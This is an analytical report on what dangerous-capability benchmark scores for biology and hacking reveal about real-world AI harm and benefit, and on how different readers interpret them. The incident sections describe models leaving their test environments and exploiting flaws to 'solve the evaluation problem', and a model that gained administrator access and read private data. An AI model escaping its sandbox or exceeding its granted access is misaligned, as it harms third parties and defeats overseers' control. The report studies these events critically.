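Ho and Berg called for trials in real laboratories, and the largest so far began 13 days after they published. In that trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their usual safety filters. Anthropic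 was one of the sponsors, but the funders had no authority over the design.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a full laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

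| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among people with good attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this favourable to AI if AI had no effect. The first row shows no sign of uplift, but this is weak evidence against uplift because only nine people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, lifting the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

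An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even some harm, but it makes a very large effect from those models unlikely. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. So AI probably helped somewhat with parts of the work, but there is no evidence that it helped novices complete all of it.

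Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Why AI helped more on screen than in the laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used similar models and found a much larger effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. In Anthropic's own earlier trials, too, people with access to Claude wrote much better plans, but a pilot in a real laboratory, with only eight people, found no uplift.

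The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another. Working for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) succeeded, so a lack of manual skill seemed to have stopped the rest. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials with a suitable method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Many of the others had failed at a step that needs only reading and reasoning, and the models had often given them bad advice.

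This weakens the sceptical view. If much of the failure came from bad advice, models that give better advice could be more useful in the laboratory, and test scores would be a better guide than the trial suggests. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back. But a newer model's correct answers don't show that a novice would succeed with its help.

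The trial therefore can't show how much a 2026 model would help. It also tested individuals rather than teams, supplied the materials, and let people attempt most tasks separately. Providing a laboratory could make AI look more useful to an attacker than it is, while the eight-week limit could make it look less useful. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to be public. METR (2026), a research organisation that took part, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and notes that four new frontier models came out while it ran.

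Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's inexperience as a safeguard. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet-only group mastered cell culture, which the organisers had expected to be hard, but hardly anyone in either group completed the core sequence.

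The result surprised most of the specialists too. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%, about five times the actual rate. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, and people with a record of accurate forecasting came closest, with 16%. After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7% from a repeat with 2026 models, though they may have overcorrected for having guessed too high the first time.

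### Harm outside the test

For hacking, two incidents provide evidence from real systems. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that misused its AI, and it later described the operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). OpenAI acknowledges the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

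These cases are evidence that hacking scores reflect something beyond the test. Anthropic had also recorded a doubling of hacking ability in six months before it reported the espionage, so its tests at least got the direction of change right. Hacking tests have an advantage here because the model works on the same kind of software that an attacker would target, and the work requires no manual skill.

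Still, two cases don't show how much more harm follows from a higher benchmark score. The espionage case has no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the same people would have achieved without AI. In the Hugging Face case, the models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI said they were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", according to Fortune (2026). The incident is evidence of the models' ability and of poor control over them, but not of what a customer could do with a released model.

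A score can also leave out the most useful warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Someone has to look at how a model reached its result to notice this behavior, because the percentage of tasks solved counts these solutions the same as any others.

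Biology has no equivalent case. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project by itself or released a pathogen. This is reassuring about the present, but people attempt biological attacks so rarely that a few years without one are weak evidence about how much AI would help.

### Benefit outside the test

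The most direct evidence of benefit is also in software, where maintainers have fixed real flaws that models found. Outside laboratories have also confirmed that some of the proteins Claude designed bind to their targets. There are a few other similar results, and they are about as easy to overinterpret as the evidence of harm.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests that Zhang and colleagues also used, includes a check in a real laboratory. A model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly in all three runs. The model did better there than in simulation, probably because someone showed it each software error until the instructions ran. Three runs are very few, and a model that succeeds 40% of the time would pass all three about 6% of the time. The result is good evidence that the ability is real and, because this is a biosecurity test, it is also evidence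 of risk. It doesn't show that the model saved anyone time or money.

In a more ambitious example, AI agents at Shanghai Jiao Tong University planned and ran molecular-biology experiments from plain-language requests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The study also didn't measure how much the agents would help a novice.

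Commercial claims are harder to check. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs reports large performance gains for its design system but attributes them to data and methods it has not made public. By contrast, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests how well models plan the copying of DNA, states that it does not directly measure whether models improve laboratory results.

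No one seems to have run a large trial comparing how many experiments scientists finish when some have a current model and others don't. The closest evidence is the cell-culture result of Hong and colleagues. A company that trains technicians might well pay to have them succeed six days sooner. People usually cite that trial in discussions of weapons, but it is better evidence for the company's purpose than any protocol score.

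### Why precaution needs less proof than a purchase

Suppose a safeguard costs c, and without it there is a probability p of a loss L. If the safeguard would prevent the loss entirely, it pays on average when

p × L > c

or, put differently, when p is greater than c/L. If the loss would be 100 times the cost of the safeguard (L = 100c), precaution pays above a probability of 1%. At 2%, a risk team would be 98% sure that nothing would happen and should still act, because the expected loss is twice the cost.

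A laboratory choosing a model can use the same rule with different stakes. Say the model costs k and would be worth 2k if it works. Buying it is then worthwhile only if the chance that it works is above 50%. Suppose a test result persuades the risk team that there is a 5% chance of serious misuse, and persuades the laboratory that there is a 5% chance the model will work. Because 5% is five times what the risk team needs but only a tenth of what the laboratory needs, it is consistent for the risk team to act and the laboratory not to buy.

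This is how Ho and Berg could find the evidence weak and the precaution justified. It also makes a precaution a poor reason to choose a product. A developer may restrict a model because a mistake would do too much harm, even if it thinks the dangerous ability is unlikely, so customers may be wrong to take the restriction as a sign of a powerful model. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a science newsletter, argues for precaution on the grounds that in biology, missing a real danger is far worse than raising a false alarm, so waiting for certainty is also risky.

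### Where the rule runs out

The rule requires a probability, which a test score does not provide. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to get from a score to a probability. He multiplies estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would become an epidemic. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, he estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

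If L = 100c, that estimate is exactly at the rule's threshold. His range is 0.15% to 13%, so either course could be right under the rule. The estimate also depends on an effect that nobody has observed. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which Righetti co-authored, found no significant gain on a related but easier set of tasks.

Estimates based on scores have not been very stable either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different panel about a similar outbreak, the median was again 0.3%, and it fell only to 0.2% after the trial. Either the second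 panel thought the score mattered less than the first panel did, or people find it hard to predict how a result will change their minds.

The simple rule also assumes that the safeguard works perfectly. If it lowers the probability from p₀ to p₁, the condition becomes

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if developers also prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers. With L = 100c, acting is justified under the simple rule, because 1.25% is above 1%, but not under the corrected rule, because the measures reduce the risk by only 0.85 percentage points. Part of that reduction also depends on the screening law, which a developer can't enact.

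The assumption that L is 100 times c matters more than any of this. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each, and assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. The loss would then be about $20 trillion. If safeguards cost $1 billion a year, an illustrative figure, they would pay for themselves by lowering the yearly risk by 0.005 percentage points. Neither a quiz nor a trial with 153 people can detect a change that small. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the entire risk of a human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. When the possible loss is this large, the rule favours safeguards on almost any capable model, so it helps little in deciding which model needs stronger ones.

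The cost c is also uncertain, because it includes the research that safeguards prevent. In its post, METR counts refusals to answer scientific questions among the costs, and expects them to matter more as models become more useful to scientists. If lost research doubled c, the 1% threshold would become 2%. A risk team therefore needs some evidence of benefit too, even though it can act on much weaker evidence of harm than the evidence of usefulness a buyer would need.

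Timing can also change the answer. A developer that keeps control of its model can add safeguards now and relax them after a reassuring trial, or tighten them after a worrying one, but a developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't take them back. METR also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop. The rule also adds c and L as though both fell on the same people, but the developer and its customers pay for the safeguards, while most victims of an epidemic would be other people.

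## Who reads which document, and what each reader has at stake

A risk team and a laboratory can rightly draw opposite conclusions from the same score, because a mistake has different consequences for each. Other readers also have something at stake, but most of them see only one of the two documents, or someone else's account of it.

| Reader | Where the score usually reaches them | Risk of noticing only the achievement | Risk of noticing only the warning |
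|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Launch posts, analysts' advice | Paying for an ability that the public version withholds | Passing over a useful tool |
| Journalists | Launch posts, press releases, government summaries | Repeating an advertisement | Raising a false alarm |
| Investors | News reports, prospectuses | Overpaying for a company that may face bans or lawsuits | Missing a profitable investment |
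| Governments | Outside evaluators' reports, developers' briefings | Leaving hospitals and power grids unprepared | Restricting useful products and helping foreign rivals |
| Safety specialists | System cards | Missing a danger they are supposed to find | Losing credibility when no harm follows |

### Customers

Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, advised business customers to use developers' benchmark tables only to draw up a shortlist, calling them "marketing collateral first and comparison tools second". He noticed that OpenAI had taken Claude's ExploitGym scores from Mythos, which runs with fewer safety filters than the public Fable 5.1. Astra's hacking scores also came from runs without production safeguards, so the table compared versions of the two models that ordinary customers could not buy. Patience advised customers to run their own tests with the safeguards on, and to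 allow time for vetting if they need abilities that developers withhold. His employer, the research firm Futurum, works for many technology companies, though this advice is not flattering to them.

How customers react is harder to establish. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The spring's warnings about Mythos evidently did not drive customers away. The blogger thezvi considered this growth disappointing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and blamed unpopular models, Fable's data-retention terms and competition from Astra. If he is right, customers cared more about quality and convenience than about danger, but the sales figures don't show which of these causes mattered.

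In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use them widely because they are low-cost, customisable and perform almost as well as the best models. The US government had publicly warned of security flaws in DeepSeek's models in September 2025. That warning may have reduced demand for Chinese models, but it did not end it.

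### Journalists

A journalist can write about a dangerous-capability score as an achievement or as a warning. Five articles on four models, published between June and September 2026, give some idea of the choices journalists make, though the sample is small and not random.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) opens by presenting Astra as both an achievement and a warning, with the "enormous" gains beside the Critical threshold. It later remarks that the hacking results are difficult to treat as just another benchmark. The article warns that all the figures come from OpenAI. It also states that OpenAI did not compare Astra with the latest models from Anthropic or Google, although Patience describes such comparisons on the launch page. It reports Astra's 100% on ExploitBench and its predecessor's 78.5%, but omits Astra's 39.0% on newer flaws and OpenAI's caution that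 Astra may have remembered some of the flaws in ExploitBench. A reader could therefore learn the correct classification but have a poor idea of what the score measures.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The South China Morning Post presented the result as a ranking, under the headline *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The line below the headline compares Kimi K3's 32.2% with an average of 76.2% for unnamed US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also leads with the ranking, but immediately adds that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

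Three weeks later, another Chinese developer, Z.ai, announced that it would delay the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) treats this mainly as a warning that such abilities could soon reach the public. All three headlines about Chinese models compare them with American ones. This comparison makes Kimi K3's low score look like a failure in a race and GLM-5.3's high score look like a threat, but a model that scores well below an American one can still be capable enough to do harm.

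When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fortune (2026) called its hacking abilities "dangerous skills" and reported the company's confidence in its new guardrails. So none of the five articles simply celebrates a hacking score. In October 2025, however, Buntz used a press release to report that Claude outperformed humans on biology laboratory protocols, and did not mention biological weapons. The difference may arise because most readers recognise hacking as a threat, while a score for correcting laboratory procedures sounds harmless unless someone explains the risk.

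### What a label can do by itself

People can judge the same thing differently depending on whether a description stresses the good or bad side of a fact, an effect psychologists call attribute framing. In an experiment Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth published in 1988, people rated ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat" on qualities such as taste and greasiness. Those who saw the "lean" label rated the beef more favourably. The difference shrank when people tasted it.

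Some AI results can be stated as either a success rate or a failure rate. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of advanced hacking requests and failed to complete 5.0%, and a seller or a critic could choose either figure. But a launch post and a risk report usually differ in more than how they describe a result. They may compare a model with different people, allow different numbers of attempts or use different tests, so a reader who reacts differently to them may be responding to different information.

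The tasting result suggests that direct experience weakens the effect of a label. A customer can try a coding model before paying for it, but few people can check a hacking score themselves, and hardly anyone can safely check a biological one. Labels may therefore matter more for these scores than for ordinary benchmarks.

In three online experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) had 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms. This is evidence that warnings affect opinion, but the headlines contained no test scores. No published experiment seems to have tested the same dangerous-capability score presented both as an achievement and as a warning, so it is unknown how much the framing in these documents affects readers.

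### Investors

Anthropic and OpenAI were both private when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so neither had a public share price that could show how investors reacted. Shares in listed security companies are a poor substitute, because investors might sell them expecting more attacks or expecting Anthropic to take the companies' business.

Analysts discussed what the restriction meant for Anthropic's finances. Days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) suggested that the model might be both too dangerous and too expensive to sell widely. An investor note, PitchBook's *神话* ("Mythos"), described withholding a model as an industry standard and estimated that Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2026 would be about $15 billion. The company made $33.24 billion in the first nine months, more than twice the estimate for the full year, which suggests that a hazard rating is little help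 in predicting sales.

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose the main risks to its business, so the prospectus is a third account of the abilities described in launch posts and risk reports. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, or 28%. In SpaceX's filing, they filled 38 of more than 250 pages, at most 15%. OpenAI has also filed for a share offering, but outsiders cannot make the same comparison because the filing was confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

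In a risk report, Anthropic asks whether a model could help someone cause mass casualties, while in the prospectus it asks how such an event would affect the company's reputation, costs and revenue. The prospectus also warns that the business could suffer if AI progresses "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models."

Some of these disclosures are less reassuring than the product documents. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic can't guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. Someone may also bypass its safeguards or disable them by accident, and checks on customers vary by sales channel. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* adds that four Anthropic models had broken into other organisations' systems. One gained administrator privileges, changed settings and read a person's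 private information.

Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* calls it one of the decade's wildest prospectuses. But thezvi thinks it plays down the danger, because Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly and treats most control problems as ordinary engineering. He also notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can do much of the work of building their successors. Investors are therefore paying partly for an ability that Anthropic once tracked as a reason for stronger safeguards.

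The length of the risk section is weak evidence of sincerity. Companies that go public commonly list many risks, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors can sue if a company hides a danger, and disclosing it makes suing harder, so lawyers have good reason to include everything. That legal risk also makes the prospectus hard to dismiss as advertising.

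The market's reaction is difficult to interpret:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Price or valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Discussions before the filing | About $2 trillion |
| 10 November | Anthropic sets a price range | $70 to $78 a share |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the final price | $83 a share, or about $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | Trading opens | $111.50 a share |
| 19 November | Trading closes | Just over $97 a share |

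Between early October and the offering, the expected valuation, counting all the shares that employees and others could claim, fell by a quarter. The fall could reflect the warnings or the $567 million third-quarter operating loss that Anthropic reported in that period. On the first day, the shares gained 17% while US indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The gain shows that many buyers wanted the shares after 93 pages of warnings. It doesn't show whether the warnings attracted them or put them off, because Anthropic had described the main dangers for years and investors had presumably taken them into account.

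That day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. His promise is stronger than the February safety policy, from which Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause even if other companies did not. It also goes further than the prospectus, if thezvi is right that the prospectus commits Anthropic to slowing down only together with the rest of the industry. An investor who wants to know what the company would give up for safety will find a different commitment in each document.

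### Governments

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, has to assess both the dangers of AI models and the state of international competition. Its September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones counted hacking ability as performance. The best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". He added that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

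The same announcement reports that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI thus presented DeepSeek's low hacking skill as a shortcoming and its compliance with malicious requests as a risk. Both points are fair by themselves, but low skill makes that compliance less dangerous, and CAISI does not assess the two together in the announcement.

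CAISI continued to list hacking tests as measures of capability. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, put CVE-Bench results in the same table as tests of general knowledge. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 on CVE-Bench, and GPT-5 scored 65.6. OpenAI later used CVE-Bench to help decide whether to rate GPT-5.5 High or Critical.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published a table for DeepSeek V4 Pro with the note "higher is better". On 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 scored 32%, a figure CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks. CAISI then combined hacking with software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics to produce one estimate of ability for each model. It assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

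p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI put its estimates of model ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best US models.

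The five fields have equal weight, so a model that improved only at hacking would rise on this scale and appear to be catching up. That is reasonable in a measure of competition, but a reader can't use the combined estimate to judge danger. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also raised the suspicion that CAISI had a political agenda, because CAISI measured a widening gap while an independent index showed a steady one. CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw the results, and developers could not have trained on some of the tests because they are not public. The two measures may differ because they cover different tasks, without any bias on CAISI's part.

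By July, CAISI was giving the danger more prominence. The CAISI (2026) assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 found that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in hacking ability and GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in general ability. In the full report, CAISI noted that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks, and that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

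*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) takes a similar approach. A chart note reads "Higher success rate indicates greater cyber capability", which does not imply that a higher score is good news. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best US models did so on an average of 20. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

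Older results make these scores look more worrying. Opus 4.6 had completed an average of 16 steps in the same attack. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had done the same in results OpenAI published in April, when it classed that model as High. In July, the institutes said Kimi K3 was significantly below the best models but could, once it had access, attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own. A model can be far behind the leaders and still be as dangerous as one that caused concern three months earlier.

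The comparison is also less useful to a defender than it seems, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions have them on. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights, and the model's safeguards hadn't prevented attacks in the tests. Someone without trusted access may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger American model that refuses their requests.

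The UK's AI Security Institute has measured the gap between closed and open-weight models and considered what it means for cyber defence. It put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Officials worried about competition and those worried about attacks can agree that a shrinking gap is bad for the United States and Britain. They may disagree about the remedy, because a faster American programme would restore the lead but could also produce more dangerous models.

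In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee finds both that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance and that the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and sharing information about threats. Better American open-weight models might reduce dependence on China, but attackers could download them too.

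Governments have also passed on developers' warnings. In an open letter to businesses, quoted by TechCentral.ie, the British government cited Mythos as a sign of how fast AI's abilities and potential threats were growing. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that disputes in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. The US government also restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, which is stronger evidence of concern than any letter because it interrupted an American company's sales.

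### What the law requires

No major disclosure rule requires a launch post to agree with a risk report, but several limit how far the two can diverge:

| Rule | Main requirement | Effect on a launch post |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic risks | May not contain materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
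| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53 | No duty to repeat the risk findings |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, and publish a summary where the risks require it | No duty to repeat the risk findings |
| US securities law | Companies may not mislead investors about important facts | Covered if investors would rely on it |
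| US consumer law | Companies may not deceive customers in ways that affect their choices | Covered as advertising |

SB 53 comes closest to requiring consistency, because its ban on misleading statements extends beyond official reports. If a developer wrote in a launch post that its model posed no catastrophic risk while its own tests suggested otherwise, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It also doesn't cover a developer that advertises a true score but leaves out the danger, unless the omission makes something else in the post misleading.

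US securities law has a similar limit. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, but not over silence alone. A post that gave a correct hacking score without mentioning risk would be hard to challenge on this ground, though it would be easier to challenge one that claimed a model had passed its safety tests but omitted an important failure. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, its launch posts can affect its share price, so its lawyers have more reason to compare the posts with its other documents.

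The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so an accurate footnote may not make up for a misleading headline. Competitors can also sue over false comparisons. These rules could apply to a benchmark table that misstates a rival's score, but a developer can still choose a favourable test or baseline if it describes the result accurately.

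Publishing a warning has legal risks. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A developer's own risk report might help such plaintiffs prove that the developer knew what its models could do. Companies therefore have a reason to word their warnings cautiously, but SB 53 discourages them from understating the danger.

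Drug advertising shows that a stricter rule is possible. In the United States, prescription drug advertisements must present benefits and risks in fair balance, so manufacturers can't leave side effects to a separate technical document. A similar rule for AI would be harder to apply, because regulators approve a drug's label before the company can advertise the drug, and no regulator approves a system card.

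### Safety specialists and the STREAM standard

Safety specialists are the most likely to read a whole system card. Their judgement reaches officials and journalists, so a missing detail can mislead people who never open the card. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard to make such gaps easier to spot. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote a checklist of 28 criteria for biological and chemical benchmarks.

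A developer that follows STREAM explains which threat a test concerns and what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It gives a sample question, the number of questions and the scoring method. It names the exact model version, describes the safeguards and elicitation, and reports the number of runs and the uncertainty. It also describes the human experts behind any baseline and states what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

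Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them usually graded each test separately before all three discussed it, and they invited the companies to object. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were not neutral about its value. The reports predate STREAM, so the paper surveys existing practice more than it tests compliance.

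Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would disprove its conclusions. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

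Two of the gaps could have changed how readers understood the risk. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its scores looked like ordinary progress. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. On one of the six, though, the experts took a harder version than the model did.

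OpenAI had tested o3 on multiple-choice virology questions with one correct answer each. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no increase in danger. When SecureBio later asked the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real gain. This can happen without the developer intending it, and OpenAI did explain a similar change of format for ProtocolQA in o3's report.

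STREAM would also catch some problems in later documents, such as the expert baselines missing from the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and the two descriptions of the 54% on ProtocolQA. But McCaslin and colleagues designed it to improve reporting, not to judge whether a test is good or whether the developer has drawn the right conclusion about risk. The first version doesn't cover hacking, although they think it would be fairly easy to extend. It also applies only to model reports, so a developer could follow every STREAM item in its system card and still put a score of 100% without context at the top of its launch post.
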